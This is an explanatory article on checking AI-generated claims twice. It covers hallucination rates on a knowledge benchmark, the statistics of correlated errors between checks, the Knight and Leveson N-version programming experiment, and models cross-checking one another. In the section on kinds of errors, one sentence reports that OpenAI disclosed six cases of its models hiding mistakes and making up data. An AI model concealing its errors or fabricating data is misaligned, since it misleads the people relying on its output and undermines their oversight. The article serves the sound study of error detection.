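# Redundancy and Independent Cross-Checking of AI-Generated Claims

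## What it means to check a claim twice

Large language models sometimes make false claims. A common safeguard is to check each claim in a second way before anyone relies on it. Engineers call the general idea redundancy, which means adding a second part that can do the same job in case the first fails. A claim here is a single statement that can be true or false, such as a date, a figure or an account of what a document contains. A check is any step that accepts or rejects a claim before someone uses it, such as having a person or a second model read it, looking it up in a source or doing a calculation. Two checks often miss the same false claims, which limits how much the second one helps.

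### From output to use

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample question from its test of factual knowledge, which asks for the higher heating value of coal coke in million Btu (a unit of heat) per short ton. The higher heating value is the total heat a fuel gives off when it burns. The right answer is 24.8, and the paper's example of a wrong answer is 28.0.

Suppose an analyst at a steel company asks a model this question and gets 28.0. The analyst copies the figure into a spreadsheet, multiplies it by the 100,000 short tons that the plant burns in a year, and reports 2.8 trillion Btu. The true total is 2.48 trillion, so the reported figure is 13% too high. Everyone after the analyst accepts the figure without checking it, including the manager who signs the report, and the company uses it to set its budget.

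The claim could be checked at several points on this path. Before entering the model's answer in the spreadsheet, the analyst could ask a different model or look the figure up in a published table of heat contents. After calculating the total, the analyst could compare it with the plant's measured heat output from last year. The manager could check at sign-off, though by then the report may show only the total and not where the 28.0 came from. Early checks have the advantage that the claim has not yet been combined with other figures. An audit after the budget has gone out might also find the error, but it could only repair the damage.

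Someone also has to make the claim specific before a check can mean much. In one draft question for their test, Jackson and colleagues asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, but many cases fit. They revised it to ask for the case that the Privy Council, a court of final appeal in London, decided in 2020. They dropped another question, about a copper mine's output, because it was too ambiguous to repair. AI prose is full of statements as vague as that first draft, which a reviewer can accept without testing anything.

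### Redundancy in engineering

Some aircraft carry three copies of the same flight-control component. With two copies, a disagreement shows that one is faulty, but not which one. With three, the system can follow whichever two agree, which is called two-out-of-three voting. If the copies fail independently and each fails on one flight in 100, at least two will fail on only about three flights in 10,000.

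That arithmetic no longer holds if one fault can take out several copies together, which engineers call common-cause failure. Two power supplies plugged into the same socket both stop when the socket fails. Software is especially vulnerable because identical programs contain identical flaws, so three copies of a faulty program will make the same error and a majority vote will accept it. The usual remedy is dissimilar redundancy, in which the backup works on a different principle, as when a car has both hydraulic and mechanical brakes. Even dissimilar backups make a system more complex, and people may take less care when they know a backup exists.

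The same applies to claims. If three models answer the coal coke question with 24.8, 24.8 and 28.0, a vote removes the error. But if all three learned the figure from the same mistaken web page, the vote is unanimous for 28.0. Voting can't reveal a shared error, which is a false claim that every check accepts, because it only compares the answers with one another.

Repeating the same check is therefore a weak form of redundancy. It does catch intermittent faults. A model may make a mistake on one run and answer correctly on the next, and a tired reader may notice on Tuesday an error they missed on Monday. But if the model learned 28.0 in training, asking five times will mostly produce 28.0 five times, and the agreement will look like confirmation. Useful redundancy means several checks on the same claim that can fail in different ways.

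Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the benchmarking firm's current page on the same knowledge test, also lists a test of legal work that checks each piece in two different ways. A panel of three judges grades the work against a list of criteria, and a separate step compares it with the source documents. Work that meets every criterion but contains a material fabrication gets no credit, so the firm evidently expects some fabrications to get past the criteria.

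### Measuring a check

Suppose, for illustration, that a model makes 100 claims, 20 of them false, and a reviewer checks them all.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| True claims | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The catch rate is the share of false claims that the check rejects, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of true claims that the check wrongly rejects, here 8 of 80, or 10%. After the review, 76 claims remain, and 4 of them, about 5%, are false.

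The share of claims a reviewer judges correctly, here 88%, can be a badly misleading measure of the reviewer's performance. A reviewer who accepted everything without reading would judge 80 of the 100 claims correctly but catch none of the false ones. False alarms also matter, since a third of the claims this reviewer rejected were true, and someone must either spend time rechecking and restoring them or do without them.

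A second check with a catch rate of 75% misses 5 of the 20 false claims, and its value depends on which 5. If its misses are unrelated to the reviewer's, it will on average catch 3 of the 4 false claims that the reviewer let through. If its misses include all 4, it catches none of them, even though its catch rate is still 75%. Multiplying the two miss rates gives the expected share of false claims that get past both checks only if the checks are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely.

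### The errors a check has to find

Every catch rate is measured on a particular mix of errors, and a check that is good at finding one kind may miss another.

The easiest fabrication to expose is an invented source, such as a court case or journal article that does not exist, because searching for the title usually reveals the problem. Invented data are harder to expose because a made-up measurement has no title to search for. Constantin (2026) reported in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that OpenAI had disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data.

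A real source that does not support the claim attached to it is a harder error to catch than an invented source. A reviewer who only confirms that the title is genuine and the link works will miss every error of this kind. The reviewer has to open the document, find the passage and compare it with the claim.

A plain wrong fact, like the 28.0, often comes with no source, and the checker has to find one. An outdated fact was once true. A model's built-in knowledge stops before its release date. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives April 2026 as the cut-off for a model that OpenAI released in September 2026. Unless that model looks things up, it can give the holder of an office or the text of a regulation as it stood in April. Another model with a similar cut-off is likely to give the same outdated answer, and so is any web page that nobody has updated, so the checker needs to look at the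 source's date as well as its content.

Checking a text claim by claim works least well for omissions. Every statement in a summary can be true while a fact that would change the reader's mind is missing, so the reviewer finds nothing to reject. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a 14-point drop for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on one question-answering test, and attributes it to the model leaving out key facts more often than its predecessor did. One way to catch omissions is to write down a claim that the text only implies, such as that it lists every exception to a rule, and check that claim. The reviewer then has to compile a list of exceptions from another source and compare it with the text.

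### Why errors are hard to see

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. It can easily produce good grammar, an assured tone and a suitable number of decimal places this way, whether or not it has the particular fact. People tend to sound assured and precise when they know the fact. Someone who half remembers a figure will often round it or hedge, so readers have learned to take vagueness as a warning.

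The coal coke answers give readers little of that warning. The wrong answer, "28.0 million Btu per short ton", has the right unit, the right precision and a believable size. If anything, it looks more complete than the correct example, which is just "24.8". The only sample answer that would put a reader on guard is the one where the model declines to give a value without consulting a reliable source.

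Jackson and colleagues observe that models frequently give confident but incorrect answers when they are uncertain. Following earlier work by Kalai and colleagues, they blame much of this on how developers test models. Most tests count only correct answers. A guess may earn a point while "I don't know" earns none, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that declines when unsure. Their test subtracts a point for each wrong answer and gives zero for declining.

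### How often leading models are wrong

That test, AA-Omniscience, is a convenient way to measure current error rates if one reads its best-known figure correctly. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields including law, health, business and software. The models work without search or other tools, under instructions to answer only if they are confident. A grading model then marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

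The "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly, rather than declining to answer, on the questions it fails to get right. The rate excludes correct answers, so a model that got 99 questions out of 100 right and guessed wrongly on the last would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

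The published rates differed widely in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Artificial Analysis put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. These figures can be used to calculate the quantities that matter more to someone about to rely on an answer. The last two columns below were calculated this way, as were the entries marked "about" and the range for GPT-6.2 Astra's correct answers.

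| Model and effort setting | Correct, % of all questions | Hallucination rate, % | Wrong, % of all questions | Wrong, % of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 11 | 4–5 | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | about 57 | 12 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65 | 50 | 17 | 21 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 65–79 | 59 | 12–21 | 14–24 |

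The final column excludes partially correct answers. GPT-6.2 Astra appears as a range because we know only that its accuracy is lower than Claude Fable 5.2's and higher than the other models'.

Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, shows why the distinction matters. It gets more questions right than any other model, but when it doesn't get one right, it has usually given a wrong answer rather than declined. Gemini 4 Argon gets fewer than half the questions right but is safer to quote because it often declines. The last column is the relevant one for someone checking output, since a declined question produces no claim to check. On questions like these, a reviewer would face about 4 false answers in every 100 from Argon and about 21 from Opus 5.5.

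These numbers vary with the model's effort setting and the choice of questions. According to Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is only 4% at medium effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported 15% for Argon in September on an older question set, so figures from the two versions can't be compared directly. On that older set, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its GPT-6 Astra. The best net score in the original results of November 2025 was 4.8. Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67, on a revised set from which the firm has removed questions that had become too easy.

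The rates also don't carry over directly to everyday use. The questions are deliberately written for specialists, and the models cannot look anything up, so the test probably overstates how often a model with a search tool gets an ordinary fact wrong. The test also understates errors in other ways, because few users tell a model that declining is better than guessing, and because questions with a single short answer measure wrong facts but not misread sources or omissions.

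## How much protection a second check gives

The protection a second check adds depends on each check's miss rate and on the error correlation between the two, which measures how strongly they tend to miss the same claims.

### What gets past both checks

Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of false claims and a checking model misses 5%. Out of 1,000 false claims, the reviewer accepts 100. If the model's misses are independent of the reviewer's, the model accepts 5 of those 100, so 0.5% of the false claims (10% times 5%) get past both.

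To put a number on how much the misses overlap, give a check a score of 1 for each false claim it misses and 0 for each one it catches. The average score is the miss rate, p. The standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary, is √(p(1−p)). The error correlation, r, is the share of false claims that both checks miss, minus the share that both would miss by chance, divided by the two standard deviations:

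r = (share both miss − p1·p2) ÷ √(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

Solving for the share that both miss gives:

share both miss = p1·p2 + r·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to pairs of language models that judge the same claims. For the reviewer and the checking model, the square root is about 0.065. A correlation of 0.3 therefore adds about 2 percentage points to the original 0.5%, so about 2.5% of false claims get past both.

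The miss rates p1 and p2 alone limit the share of false claims that both checks miss. That share can't exceed the smaller of the two rates, here 5%, because any claim missed by both is missed by the better check. It also can't be less than p1 + p2 − 1, or zero if that is negative. This lower limit only matters for poor checks. For example, two checks that each miss 60% of false claims must miss at least 20% in common.

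| How the misses overlap | False claims past both, per 1,000 | Of the reviewer's 100 misses, the model catches | Of the model's 50 misses, the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Independently | 5 | 95 | 45 |
| r = 0.3 | 25 | 75 | 25 |
| As much as possible (r ≈ 0.69) | 50 | 50 | 0 |

In the worst case, the reviewer misses every claim that the model misses and so adds no protection. The correlation between their errors is still only 0.69, because the reviewer also misses 50 claims that the model catches.

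Someone who knows both miss rates but nothing about r can therefore count on no more protection than the better check gives alone. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) proves a general result of this kind. When there are two possible states and two actions, such as accepting or rejecting a claim that may be true or false, the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff uses one source and ignores the rest. Maximizing the guaranteed payoff is very cautious, and anyone with some evidence about r can do better.

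The formula also helps in choosing a second check. If a source look-up replaced the checking model and missed 20% of false claims, independently of the reviewer, 2% would get past both checks instead of 2.5%, even though the look-up is four times as likely as the model to miss a false claim. But Gorbett and colleagues warn that a more diverse checker may make more errors. An independent look-up that missed 30% would let 3% through, more than with the checking model.

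Multiplying the miss rates of two positively correlated checks underestimates how often both miss a false claim, and by a larger factor when the checks are more accurate. If each check misses 10% of false claims and r is 0.3, 3.7% of false claims get past both, about four times the 1% that independence predicts. If each misses only 1%, about 0.3% get past both, which is 31 times the predicted 0.01%.

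### How likely an accepted claim is to be false

A reader sees only the claims that passed, and wants to know how many of those are false. Bayes' rule gives the answer. Let f be the share of claims that are false at the start, m the share of false claims that both checks accept, and a the share of true claims that both accept. Then:

share of accepted claims that are false = f·m ÷ (f·m + (1−f)·a)

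In this example, 1,000 of 10,000 claims (10%) are false and the other 9,000 are true. That share lies between the 4% and 21% of answers that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 got wrong on the AA-Omniscience test. For now, we assume that neither check ever rejects a true claim.

If the checks are independent, they accept 5 false claims along with the 9,000 true ones, so about 1 in 1,800 accepted claims is false. If r is 0.3, they accept about 25 false claims, or 1 in 370. In the worst case they accept 50, or 1 in 180, the same rate as the checking model without a reviewer.

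The share of claims that are false before checking matters as much as the checks do. If half were false, the same two checks at r = 0.3 would leave about 1 accepted claim in 40 false. A pair of checks that is adequate for a model that rarely makes false claims may therefore be inadequate for one that often does.

### When the checker shares the author's errors

A checker can also share errors with whoever wrote the text, for example when both are models that learned from the same mistaken web page.

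Suppose a text contains 50 false claims, and 20 of them are errors the checker shares with the author. The check catches 90% of the other 30 but none of the shared ones. It therefore catches 27 of the 50 false claims, or 54%, and misses 23. Applying the 90% rate to all 50 would give an estimate of only 5 missed.

The 90% figure could have come from an honest test in which the testers planted only ordinary mistakes, such as altered dates and swapped names.

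Raising the check's catch rate on ordinary errors from 90% to 99% helps little here, since about 20 false claims would still get through. Adding another check with the same blind spot would also leave about 20. Halving the number of shared errors, perhaps by using a checker that works from different information, would leave 14.

### Adding more checks

One way to express the loss from correlation is the effective number of checks, meaning the number of independent checks that would carry as much information as the correlated ones in use. It comes from the arithmetic of averages. If one check's error has variance v (the square of its standard deviation), the average of n independent checks has variance v/n. When every pair among k checks has correlation r, the variance of their average is larger, at (v/k)·(1 + (k−1)r). Setting the two expressions equal gives:

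effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k−1)r)

As k grows, this approaches 1/r and never passes it.

| Number of checks | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

When r is 0.3, a hundred checks carry less information than four independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to a panel of nine language models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39 on one task, and found the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent models. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each extra source can fall very quickly.

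The effective number summarizes information, and using it as an exponent is a mistake. Two checks that each miss 10% of false claims and have a correlation r of 0.3 have an effective number of 1.5. Raising 10% to the power of 1.5 suggests that about 3% of false claims get past both checks, but the joint-miss formula gives 3.7%. The effective number also assumes that every pair of checks has roughly the same correlation.

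The usual argument for large panels is the Condorcet jury theorem, which dates from 1785. If voters answer a yes-or-no question, are each more likely to be right than wrong, and err independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the number of voters grows, and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of nine 90%, and a majority of 101 more than 99.99%.

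Independence is the assumption that fails, and it can fail even if the voters never speak to one another. Suppose 80% of claims are straightforward, and each voter is right about those 85% of the time. The other 20% are misleading, and each voter is right about them only 10% of the time. Each voter is still right 70% of the time overall. As the panel grows, the majority gets nearly all the straightforward claims right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy levels off at 80%.

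### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The best-known test of the independence assumption comes from software engineering. In the late 1970s, researchers proposed N-version programming, in which several people or teams separately write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority result. Predictions that this would be very reliable assumed that the versions would fail independently.

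Knight and Leveson tested this experimentally in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that they would not filter the same faults out of every program.

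This produced 27 programs, 9 from Virginia and 18 from Irvine. The researchers ran each one on a million random cases. For each case, they compared the program's 241 yes-or-no results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests, and counted any discrepancy as a failure.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software blog Shape of Code, calculates that if the failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed together on about 127 of the million cases. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such cases, including two on which eight programs failed. Their test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

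Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, but the two comparisons can give different results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and every shared fault the researchers examined appeared in programs from both universities.

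#### The dispute

The paper drew years of criticism, mostly from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and three of his former students. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes their objections at length. The critics argued that the students in the experiment had followed a casual development process, that the programs were small and poorly tested, and that a more disciplined experiment at Los Angeles had found very few identical faults.

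Knight and Leveson answered most of these criticisms well. Their programs failed less often than those in the earlier Los Angeles experiments that had published failure rates, so poor quality was an unlikely explanation. The later Los Angeles experiment had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided. Two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so a low count of identical faults doesn't establish independence. Knight and Leveson also pointed to a 20-program NASA experiment that had rejected the hypothesis of independent failures too. John Kelly, one of the critics, had been on the team that ran it.

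Butler and Finelli raised a practical objection to the assumption in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment could justify it at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. But Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, later described fault correlation as still debatable among researchers. Lyu had been another of the critics.

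Knight and Leveson (1986) rejected the assumption that programs fail independently for one problem, and said that the result might not extend to others. People sometimes cite it as proof that redundancy in software doesn't work, which goes well beyond that conclusion. Using their data, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* that a two-out-of-three vote failed about 19 times less often than a single program, on average. That is a large gain, but the published failure counts imply that it would have been more than 600 times if the programs had failed independently.

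The 19-fold gain may not hold elsewhere. In the NASA data, Littlewood and colleagues found gains from about 2-fold to 64-fold, depending on the test conditions. The averages also hide a lot of variation between groups of programs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that some of the three-program votes in the 1986 data were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

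#### Why separate work fails together

Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that people working separately go wrong in the same places. Littlewood and colleagues describe a model by Eckhardt and Lee that makes this precise. Define the difficulty of a case as the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. The chance that two separately written programs both fail on a random case is then:

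chance both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

If two programs failed independently, the chance that both fail on a random case would be the square of the average failure probability. The actual chance is that square plus the variance in difficulty across cases, where a case's difficulty is the probability that a program fails on it. The variance is zero only if every case is equally difficult, so programmers who work in complete isolation should still produce programs that fail together more often than independence predicts.

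The same reasoning applies to reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each miss 2.5% of false claims when the error is easy to spot and 40% when it is hard, and one false claim in five is hard. Each reviewer then misses 10% overall. If their errors are independent within each difficulty level, 3.25% of false claims get past both, compared with 1% if their errors were independent overall. The correlation between their errors is 0.25. Keeping the reviewers apart won't remove this correlation, but giving one of them a different method might, if claims that are hard to judge by reading are easy to judge by calculation.

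#### The experiment with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. Working from the original specification, five agent systems produced 48 programs in three programming languages that passed the 200 initial tests. Across a million cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common fault was calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs had this fault, including programs written by agents from different companies.

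Voting helped here as well. Single programs failed on an average of 387 cases, while votes among three programs failed on an average of 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 cases, but no vote failed on more than 419. Two programs could outvote a very bad third one, but voting gave no protection when two of the three had the same fault.

A larger study of simpler tasks also found a limited benefit. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs by twelve models on 224 problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain.

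### How false alarms add up

If any one check can reject a claim, adding a check never lets more false claims through. It does cost true ones, because a true claim now has to satisfy every check. If each of k independent checks has a false alarm rate of a, the share of true claims that at least one of them rejects is:

share of true claims rejected = 1 − (1−a)^k

If each check has a false alarm rate of 5%, two independent checks together reject about 10% of true claims, five reject 23% and ten reject 40%. Correlation lowers these rates. If two checks tend to raise false alarms on the same claims, with a correlation of 0.3, together they reject about 8% of true claims.

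A team can reduce false alarms by requiring more than one check to object, but more false claims will then get through. For example, a team might run three independent checks on 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, where each check misses 10% of false claims and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. If one objection is enough to reject a claim, the team will reject about 135 true claims and accept 0.05 false ones on average. If two are required, it will reject about 7 true claims and accept 1.4 false ones.

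| Reject a claim when | False claims accepted, of 50 | True claims rejected, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one check objects | 0.05 | 135 |
| At least two object | 1.4 | 7 |
| All three object | 14 | 0.1 |

The strictest rule accepts almost no false claims, but nearly three-quarters of the 185 claims it rejects are true. A majority vote cuts the rejections to about 56 but accepts one or two false claims. Which rule is better depends on how much harm a false claim would do and how long it takes to recheck a rejected one. The figures for accepted false claims assume the checks err independently, so they would be higher with real checks.

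## Checking one AI model with another

A language model can check a claim in seconds and at little cost, so people often add a second model as their first check. They can ask the same model again, have it review its own answer, ask a different model, or poll several models and take a vote. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on questions with known answers, where a wrong answer stands in for a false claim.

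### Asking the same model again

Asking a model the same question again only catches errors that change from one run to the next. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how often models repeat their failures. They wrote 544 short tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and gave each task to 18 models six times. The last column below, calculated from the models' success rates, shows how often a model that fails a task once would also fail it on the next three tries.

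| Model | Fails one try, % | Fails all four tries, % | Failures that persist, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2 | 2.1 | about 95 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.4 | 3.0 | 68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 6.6 | 4.7 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.8 | 5.8 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31.3 | 16.4 | 52 |

GPT-6.2 Astra rarely fails, but when it does, asking again almost never produces the right answer. After a failure by Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, at least one of the next three tries would succeed about half the time. These rates could be different for factual claims, because Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of their screening models had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. A model that fails four times may also give four different wrong answers, and the disagreement between them would still be a warning.

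Changing a question can expose errors that repeating it would miss. Kelly and colleagues grouped their tasks into families of four versions that differed in details such as names, layout or the order of clauses. When one of the top 12 models failed any version in a family, it usually failed only one. A user checking the heat content of coal coke could ask for it per tonne instead of per short ton, then convert the answer.

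*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested repetition on harder material, collecting 265,000 answers in batches of 50 per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model's answers were highly consistent in 77% of the results, but 48% of those consistent results were wrong.

### Asking a model to review its own answer

In a self-review, the model checks its first answer for mistakes. This can catch slips that are visible in the answer itself, such as a total that doesn't match the figures above it. Kelly and colleagues found 132 slips in a simple text procedure, mostly from small models. In 42 cases, the steps in the response led to the right result, but its last line gave a different one. Comparing the last line with the steps would have exposed the error.

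A review is less likely to help when the model lacks the fact it needs. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested whether a model's uncertainty reveals its errors. They scored each warning signal by the chance that it is higher for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the models' uncertainty scored only 0.59 because they often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

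Tests of longer reasoning point the same way, although reasoning before an answer differs somewhat from reviewing it afterwards. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of mathematical and symbolic task families on which it succeeded every time rose from 55% to 98%. The share rose only from 67% to 70% on visual tasks, where extra reasoning did little if the model had misread the picture.

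Model judges also tend to prefer text they generated themselves, according to a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng that Gorbett and colleagues cite. A judge's own mistakes can bias its grades even without this preference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. This judge passed a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It also failed right answers to questions it had got wrong, so it underrated stronger models. Self-review is the extreme case because the answer and the answer key come from the same model.

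### Asking a different model

A second model would be a much better check on the first if it made different mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested whether models do make different mistakes. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

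When two models both answered a question on Helm incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

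Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even after controlling for shared companies and designs. On Helm, agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when both models came from the same company, and about 5 points higher for each one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy. A stronger checker makes fewer errors, but a larger share of them is likely to match the errors of another strong model.

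#### Models from different families

The usual advice is to choose a checker from another model family, a group of related models from one developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by having 15 models from five families judge whether fixed claims were true. They took each model's verdict from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, rather than from its written answer.

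Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of probe that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The correlation accounted for about half of the shared error in this study, and the models' individual miss rates accounted for the rest. On average, the second model objected to about 40% of the false claims that the more accurate model accepted.

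Shared error varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, than between the family averages. Testing a pair on the kind of claims it will check is therefore much more informative than knowing who built the models. In this study, shared error was higher for written answers than for the probes, at 13.3% against 9.1% when both accepted the same share of claims. The written answers were less accurate, and their errors were about as correlated as those of the probes.

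#### How to ask

How someone uses the second model also matters. Gorbett and Jana compared several methods on small models, with up to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Asking the second model whether an answer was correct scored between 0.51 and 0.60, close to guessing. Having it answer the question itself and comparing the two answers scored between 0.76 and 0.90. These figures come from pairs of models whose accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points, usually with the stronger model as the checker. Today's much larger models may be better at judging an answer directly. Still, a user can easily ask the second model the question before showing it the first model's answer.

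Gorbett and Jana also tried a cheaper method, in which the second model reads the first model's answer without writing anything. A program records the probability p that the second model gives to each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer, and combines them into a measure called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

If the second model gives every token a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.1. If it gives each token 0.01, the perplexity is 100, which suggests an error. In one example, the first model's answer gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and the second model assigns that year a low probability. On MMLU, this signal scored 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The signal failed when the two models had the same gaps in their knowledge. For one pair of almost equally accurate models on a trivia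 test, it scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

### Why models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they can pick up the same false statement or lack the same fact. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models without internet access. Only one model correctly answered a question about a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling, which the researchers think came too late for the models' training data. Other questions that nearly every model missed depended on a government resolution whose text the models had not received, and adding more models that also lacked the text would not have supplied it.

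Developers also build and train their models in similar ways, and some train new models on the output of existing ones. Tieman and Markou suspect that all of this makes models more alike, though they did not test the causes separately (*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, 2026). Asking models to reason more carefully doesn't necessarily make their errors less correlated. When Kohli told the panel of nine models to reason step by step, the average error correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46.

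Some wrong answers are plausible enough that many models choose them. On the Colombian law questions, models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. They tended to choose a specific, plausible option when the right answer was "none of the above" or "both". Kelly and colleagues attribute 8% of wrong answers in their test to models accepting a false premise or solving the familiar version of a puzzle despite a change to a key detail. In one family of spatial tasks, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. That version accounted for 78 failed tries, compared with 11 for the other three versions combined.

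How hard the questions are for people explains little of the panel's shortfall from independent voting. Kohli measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed, and found that it accounted for only 7% of the shortfall, or 14% with a finer measure. Kelly and colleagues found that the types of task people did worst on were often the ones models did best on, and vice versa. A person may therefore catch some errors that every model misses.

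### Taking a vote

Voting works well when errors are scattered and the models are about equally accurate. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the Colombian law questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a wrong answer often got more votes.

Kohli's panel of nine models from seven families did no better. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. This resembles checking whether a source supports a claim, except that an answer counted as right if it matched the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items and its best member on 71.8%. With the same individual accuracy but independent errors, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other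 sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

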